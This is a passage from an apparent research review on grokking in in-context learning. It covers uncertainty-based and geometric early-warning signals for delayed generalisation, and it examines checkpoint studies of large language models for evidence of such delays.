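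### Why uncertainty peaks before accuracy reaches 95%

In the linear model, Qchohi and Rossi count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance ε. Let L be the excess loss, meaning how far the loss still is above its final value. Late in training, the probability of a correct prediction is approximately

erf(√(ε / 4L))

where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. The probability is 50% when L is about 1.1ε and 95% when L is ε/8. The researchers then treat "correct" and "incorrect" as two possible outcomes and compute the entropy of that pair. This entropy is highest at 50%, when either outcome is equally likely, so it has to peak before accuracy reaches 95%.

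The loss must fall by a factor of about 8.8 between the peak and 95% accuracy, which takes at most about 410 units of time at λ = 0.9 with a negligible prior term. The peak also comes later on test data than on training data, and the same delay formula gives the gap. Qchohi and Rossi conclude that uncertainty could also be used to define grokking time.

However, this peak is just the point where accuracy crosses 50%. Finding it also requires labels, because whether a prediction is correct depends on the true answer.

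The linear model's ordinary epistemic uncertainty can be computed without answers, but it doesn't show the peak. An appendix to the paper proves that this uncertainty only falls if the distribution over weights starts wider than the posterior in every direction, and only rises if the distribution starts narrower. If the distribution starts with the same intermediate width in all directions, the same equations allow the uncertainty to dip and then rise. The theory therefore supports a link between the timing of accuracy and the entropy of success, but it doesn't explain the peak measured in transformers.

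The linear model also leaves out much of what makes the transformer's delay interesting. It has no in-context examples and only one rule, so its test data correspond to new inputs on a seen task. Training is assumed to end at the true rule, so generalization can be late but can't fail. The linear model also needs fewer parameters than data points, whereas the six-layer transformer has about 146 weights per task-input combination when it trains on 256 tasks and 60% of the inputs.

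### Could it work as a detector?

A detector has to work during training. Qchohi and Rossi fitted the Laplace estimates only to finished models, so those estimates can't show that it does. The evidence on timing is a few training trajectories, in which epistemic uncertainty peaks before held-out accuracy crosses its threshold. Uncertainty later collapses, but Qchohi and Rossi write in one place that this happens when the model groks and in another that it happens before the model groks, and they give no lead time in steps.

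*On the Role of Uncertainty in In-Context Grokking*, a master's thesis (Qchohi, 2026), describes measuring uncertainty throughout training and adds a third method, Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The full text, which the university has restricted until March 2027, may provide more trajectories.

Agreement between weight settings can also be misleading. The settings are all sampled near one trained model, so they might all pick the same wrong stored task. In He and colleagues' experiments, models trained on few tasks became more confident in wrong answers as they saw more examples from a held-out task. Liu et al., in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, found that their transformers behaved like ideal Bayesian predictors on familiar kinds of task, but not necessarily when the tasks changed.

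Comparing models trained from different random starts would be a stronger check, because separately trained models are less likely to be biased by chance toward the same stored task. Qchohi and Rossi already have four such models for every setting.

A label-free measure would also be less useful in practice here than in ordinary grokking, where someone might have plenty of inputs without answers. Testing a model on a held-out task already requires giving it examples of that task with their answers. In a sequence with 31 examples, one can hide the answer to the 31st, let the model predict it from the first 30, and check the result. The model already makes this prediction as it reads the sequence, so measuring accuracy requires one pass and no additional answers, while the uncertainty estimate requires 16 or 64 passes.

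The existing 120 runs for each method would allow a fairer test. One could choose a threshold for epistemic uncertainty on half of the runs and use it to predict which of the other half solve held-out tasks. The most informative runs would be those near the boundary, where the number of tasks doesn't determine whether a run succeeds. If uncertainty predicts success only because it falls as tasks are added, it should predict poorly on those runs.

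### Two geometric warning signals

Researchers studying ordinary grokking have looked for signals in the geometry of training. One is the commutator defect, from Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*. Take two batches of training data, A and B. Update the weights using A and then B, go back to the starting point, and update them using B and then A. If the gradients are the same everywhere nearby, both routes end at the same weights. If they change from place to place, the endpoints can differ. The defect is

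distance between the endpoints / (length of the A step × length of the B step)

where both lengths refer to steps taken from the starting point.

The other signal, from Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures how neatly a network sorts inputs by their answer. It takes the vectors just before the last layer and groups them by the right answer:

ILDR = average squared distance between group centres / average squared distance of vectors from their own centre

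If the average squared distance between centres is 4 and the average squared spread within groups is 8, the ratio of the first to the second is 0.5. If the second figure then falls to 1 while the first stays the same, the ratio rises to 4. Tighter groups make it easier for the last layer to pick the right answer.

The table compares the main results on arithmetic modulo 97. Xu measured lead times up to 90% held-out accuracy and Golwala up to 95%.

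| | Commutator defect | ILDR |
|---|---|---|
| Data required | Training batches | Held-out inputs with their answers |
| Warning threshold | 10 times its early value, and at least 20 | 2.5 times its value at step 3,000 |
| Lead time | 600–1,600 steps in 12 runs | 500–1,300 steps in 8 runs |
| Average lead time | 1,117 steps | 950 steps |
| False alarms | Common | Not measured |

The commutator defect can be measured without held-out data. But in Xu's experiments it also rose to 30–50 times its early value on two arithmetic problems where the network never generalised. In runs that did generalise, it eventually reached more than 500 times its early value. The two groups overlapped early on, so this difference was visible only in hindsight. Xu therefore describes the rise as necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

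Follow-up experiments in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* covered two other problems: turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The warning came before generalization in nearly every run, though one command-following run generalized without warning. The paper reports no false positives among six control runs, but it checked whether those runs generalized, not whether the defect crossed its threshold, so this doesn't establish a low false-alarm rate.

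The signal also does little to predict when a network will generalise. Two command-following runs that differed only in their random seed both crossed the threshold at step 1,500, but one generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

Across learning rates, the follow-up fitted lead time to a power of the total time to generalize, with an exponent of about 1.18 for the command-following task. Lead time is calculated from the total time, so the two would be closely related even if the warning carried no information. Suppose the warning always came at step 1,000. A network that generalized at step 2,000 would have a lead of 1,000 steps, and one that generalized at step 100,000 would have a lead of 99,000. The exponent between those two points is about 1.17. A more useful test would be whether an earlier warning predicts earlier generalization among runs with the same settings.

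ILDR has been tested less for false alarms, since Golwala reports no ordinary runs that failed to generalise. It also predicts timing poorly. In five runs stopped 200 steps after the warning, held-out accuracy ranged from 7% to 99%.

How early the warning comes depends on how much training data the network has. With 20% of the multiplication table, it came 3,400 steps before generalization. With 40% it came 500 steps after, and with 50% it came at the same time. Golwala suggests that, with plentiful data, the network reorganizes its vectors and generalizes at almost the same time. But the 40% and 50% runs both generalized at about step 3,000, when the method was only just recording its baseline, so it couldn't have given a useful warning in either run.

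ILDR also needs the right answers for held-out inputs, and with those one can already compute the held-out loss. Golwala compares the ratio with the size of the weights and a gradient signal, both of which did worse on average, but not with the held-out loss. Since loss can improve well before accuracy does, that comparison is needed to show whether the ratio adds anything to the loss.

A third signal requires no answers. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how evenly a network's internal vectors vary across different directions. On modular arithmetic, this evenness fell below a threshold in all ten runs, on average 1,020 steps before generalization. The threshold differs between problems, so using the signal on a new problem would probably require some completed runs first. With only ten runs, the paper's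 confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 69%.

None of these papers tested its signal on in-context tasks. The commutator defect would be the easiest to transfer, because computing it requires only training batches. But a model in the modular testbed may go through several changes: it learns its first few tasks, then the rest, and later handles new inputs and new tasks. A rise in the defect wouldn't show which of these changes was coming.

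ILDR could be more specific, because one can compute it separately for seen and held-out tasks. The vectors would be taken from the position where the model predicts the final answer and grouped by the 29 possible values of z. If the ratio rose on held-out tasks while the held-out loss was still flat, it would give an earlier warning than the loss.

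## Is there evidence of this delay in large language models?

Nobody seems to have shown this delay in a large language model. That would require a model that did well on the tasks in its training data and only much later became able to infer tasks that weren't in the data. Researchers have found several other kinds of late improvement, but these involve new examples of familiar tasks or harder ways of using the prompt.

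### What would count as evidence

Evidence of a delay would have to come from checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during a single training run. Suitable checkpoints are public for OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled roughly one for every 20 billion tokens of training. A delay much shorter than that could go unnoticed. The checkpoints should also cover the whole run, because small models can gain the ability to infer new tasks and then lose it.

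The test tasks would have to be absent from the training data, which is hard to confirm when the data come from much of the web. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that found contamination levels of 1% to 45% across widely used benchmarks. Searching the training text for the exact test questions isn't enough, because a model can learn a task from other examples of it. Researchers therefore often invent tasks, such as by giving made-up words new meanings in every prompt.

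Evidence of the delay would also have to include two accuracy curves, one for seen tasks and one for held-out tasks of about the same difficulty. With only one curve, a late rise might just mean that the task was hard.

Unlike the modular experiments, which repeat the same combinations of task and input many thousands of times, language models see most of their text about once and predict each passage before training on it. A low training loss in a language model therefore already reflects some generalisation. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) make the same point in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* about text that a model can predict well without having trained on it.

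A large model also can't store much of its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens could store about 0.006 bits per token. But the same task can recur across different documents. The training data may contain many different examples of English-to-French translation, and a model could store that task without storing any of the documents.

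### Copying random tokens

Niu and colleagues tested ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and several LLaMA models. Most of their tasks used randomly chosen tokens, so the test sequences almost certainly never occurred in training. In the simplest task, a random string is followed by a target token, some unrelated tokens and then the same string again, and the model has to predict the target. The table gives some results for the largest Pythia model.

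| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copy the token that followed a ten-token string | 99.9% |
| The same, with ten different tokens inserted each time | 70.7% |
| Copy the first of four words, as in the examples | 77.8% |
| Copy the second of four words | 22.4% |
| Copy the third of four words | 29.7% |
| Copy the last of four words | 90.1% |

Recall of the training text can't explain the 99.9%, because the sequences were new to the model. But copying what followed a word or phrase the last time it appeared was probably familiar to it, since ordinary text constantly repeats names and phrases.

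The word-position task is closer to inferring a hidden rule, because only the examples show which position to copy. For the two middle positions, Pythia-12B did about as well as picking one of the four words at random. So its success at copying is much better evidence that it can use the prompt than that it can infer rules.

Models also copied rare tokens less accurately. Niu and colleagues used a token's position in the model's vocabulary as a rough measure of rarity, and its correlation with accuracy was −0.76 for Pythia-12B. They conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but isn't a symbolic algorithm that works the same way on any content.

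The same team followed the Pythia models through 143,000 training steps. In Pythia-12B, copying accuracy was close to zero up to step 512 and had begun to rise by step 1,000, first for common tokens and then for rare ones. Across the larger models, the link between rarity and accuracy weakened until about step 20,000 and then stayed roughly constant. Single-word translation, which the training text surely contained, improved gradually and much later than the copying of new random strings. This is the opposite of the order in modular arithmetic, but copying is so much easier than translation that the comparison is weak evidence about memorisation. The results show that copying rare tokens lagged behind copying common ones, but they show no delay on held-out tasks.

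The delay was longer on a harder copying test. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a 162-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens. Each test input contained 50 random sequences, and the model had to complete one from its opening tokens. The training loss levelled off after 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion. A standard measure of how well the model used context had settled earlier, after about 1.85 billion tokens. This looks like a delay on unusual examples of a familiar operation. Lv and colleagues did not test whether the model could learn tasks from examples.

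### Delays on familiar tasks

Grammar tests on small language models show the clearest delay on held-out examples. One test pairs "Raymond is selling this sketch" with the ungrammatical "Raymond is selling this sketches", and the model passes if it gives the first sentence a higher probability. Muckatira and colleagues counted an item as exposed if its key phrase, in either version, occurred word for word in the text from the first 2,000 training steps. Across five kinds of grammar, models with 60 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on exposed items 100 to 900 steps before they did on the others.

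The unexposed items follow rules that the model was trained on in other sentences, so they aren't held-out tasks. Word frequency may also explain part of the lag, because phrases that appear in a sample of web text tend to contain more common words. The comparison with random splits doesn't rule this out, since a random split mixes common and rare words in both groups. An item also counts as exposed even if its phrase first appeared after the model had learned to get it right.

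Li, Fan and Zhou studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a much larger model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They lightly tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. Benchmark accuracy improved after the loss on related passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages that the model learned later. They call this "local" grokking because it happened at different times for different groups of data.

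These curves are hard to interpret because the researchers grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model's answers became consistently correct. Each group's accuracy must therefore rise around that checkpoint, whatever the cause. Muckatira and colleagues also object that the tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the improvement. At most, the results show a delay on new questions from familiar domains.

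There is some evidence that OLMoE kept changing internally during the delay. Each layer sends its input through a few of many small sub-networks, and after the loss had levelled off, inputs from the same domain took increasingly similar routes. This similarity correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, but there were at most ten checkpoints to compare, and almost any two quantities that change steadily during training would correlate strongly.

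Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, measured how well a simple classifier could identify a task from OLMo-7B's internal vectors when the model was given four examples of it. The tasks included finding the first noun in a sentence and applying a hidden logical operation to two binary numbers. During pretraining, the classifier's accuracy and the model's own accuracy rose gradually together. In a small transformer trained on four kinds of regression problem, the two also improved together, but in sharper steps.

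Neither experiment separated seen tasks from held-out ones, so neither could show a delay of either kind. A vector that identifies a task might only reflect recognition of a familiar one. In a fully trained Llama model, AND and OR were easier to identify than XOR and XNOR, and Han and colleagues suggest this is because of how often such operations occur in text.

### New rules in every prompt

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing held-out tasks by giving each prompt its own small invented grammar. In one example, the prompt uses made-up words to define the endings -or for "big", -il for "small", -um for "one" and -nak for "many". It shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for "big many wug". The right answer is wug-or-nak, but a model that copies the ending from the most similar example would answer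 wug-or-um.

Of the 17 finished models tested, eight clearly favoured the right answer over the copied one, and Qwen3-8B wrote the right answer in 93% of prompts without being given options. Size alone didn't determine which answer a model favoured, since Pythia-12B mostly favoured the copied one while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B mostly favoured the right one.

OLMo-2-7B took a long time to learn the task. The table shows how many billions of training tokens it needed to reach each ability in two versions of the task, one with word endings and one with short codes instead of made-up words.

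| Ability | Word endings | Short codes |
|---|---|---|
| Write a combination shown in the prompt | 224 | 815 |
| Choose the missing combination more often than chance | 1,464 | 143 |
| Write the missing combination | 3,586 | 131 |

With word endings, the model could use new definitions to write the shown combinations long before it could work out the missing one. The threshold for writing was 50% for shown combinations and only 15% for missing ones, so if anything the table understates the delay. With short codes, the same model learned the missing combination first. The long delay therefore depends on how the prompt presents new rules, so it can't be a general feature of them.

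Yang and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. In the word-ending version, at some point between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the requested value ("many" in the example) began to affect the answer more than the misleading ending did, although accuracy was still below chance. This resembles the hidden progress that comes before grokking on a single table.

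But the definitions were new in every prompt, even in the easier tests, and there was no matching curve for rules the model had seen in pretraining. The delay was therefore between easier and harder uses of a new rule, much like the delay between easy and hard sequences in the pseudo-random number experiments.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found a similar order with labelled sentences. The prompts gave each kind of sentence an arbitrary label, such as "foo" for a sentence about food and "bar" for a film review. From the earliest checkpoint tested, OLMo-2 models predicted labels that had already appeared twice. When every label appeared only once, the model had to find the example that was the same kind of sentence as the query. The 7-billion-parameter model did this with 67% accuracy by 630 billion training tokens, but the 1-billion-parameter model never did, even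 after 4 trillion.

Each checkpoint was tested on only 30 prompts, so 67% means 20 right answers. Someone guessing between two labels would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The labels had no fixed meaning in any prompt, so the experiment also lacks a curve for seen tasks.

### From small models to large ones

Small transformers can do well on all their training tasks and still fail on new tasks of the same form, so a large model's good accuracy on familiar tasks doesn't show that it can infer new ones.

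If a prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", a language model can recognise the task from the reviews and labels alone, without using which label goes with which review. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls this task recognition and distinguishes it from task learning, where the model learns a new mapping from the pairs of reviews and labels. Researchers can test for task learning by swapping the labels or replacing them with arbitrary symbols, so that their usual meanings no longer help. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, so progress in one does not reliably indicate progress in the other.

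We can't predict from the small experiments when a large model will learn to infer a given kind of task, or whether it will. The threshold of about 256 tasks depends on the modular setup, and nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text. More training may not be enough. Yang and colleagues examined sixteen other series of checkpoints, and eleven were still below the study's accuracy criterion at the last checkpoint.

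Some abilities may arrive late because ordinary text gives a model little practice at them, rather than because memorisation delays them. SmolLM2-1.7B almost never wrote the missing combination. Yang and colleagues continued training it, replacing 3% of its training text with synthetic documents that define endings and then require them. After 50 million tokens, it wrote the combination in 56% of prompts. Real passages that only contained definitions did not have this effect.

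A similar method could supply the missing comparison. Researchers could mix documents about a fixed set of invented rules into a model's pretraining text, repeating each rule across many documents, and leave out other rules of the same form. Testing the model on both sets at frequent checkpoints would give comparable learning curves for seen and held-out rules while the model also learns from ordinary text. Repeating the run with more rules would show whether task diversity matters in large language models as it does in modular arithmetic.
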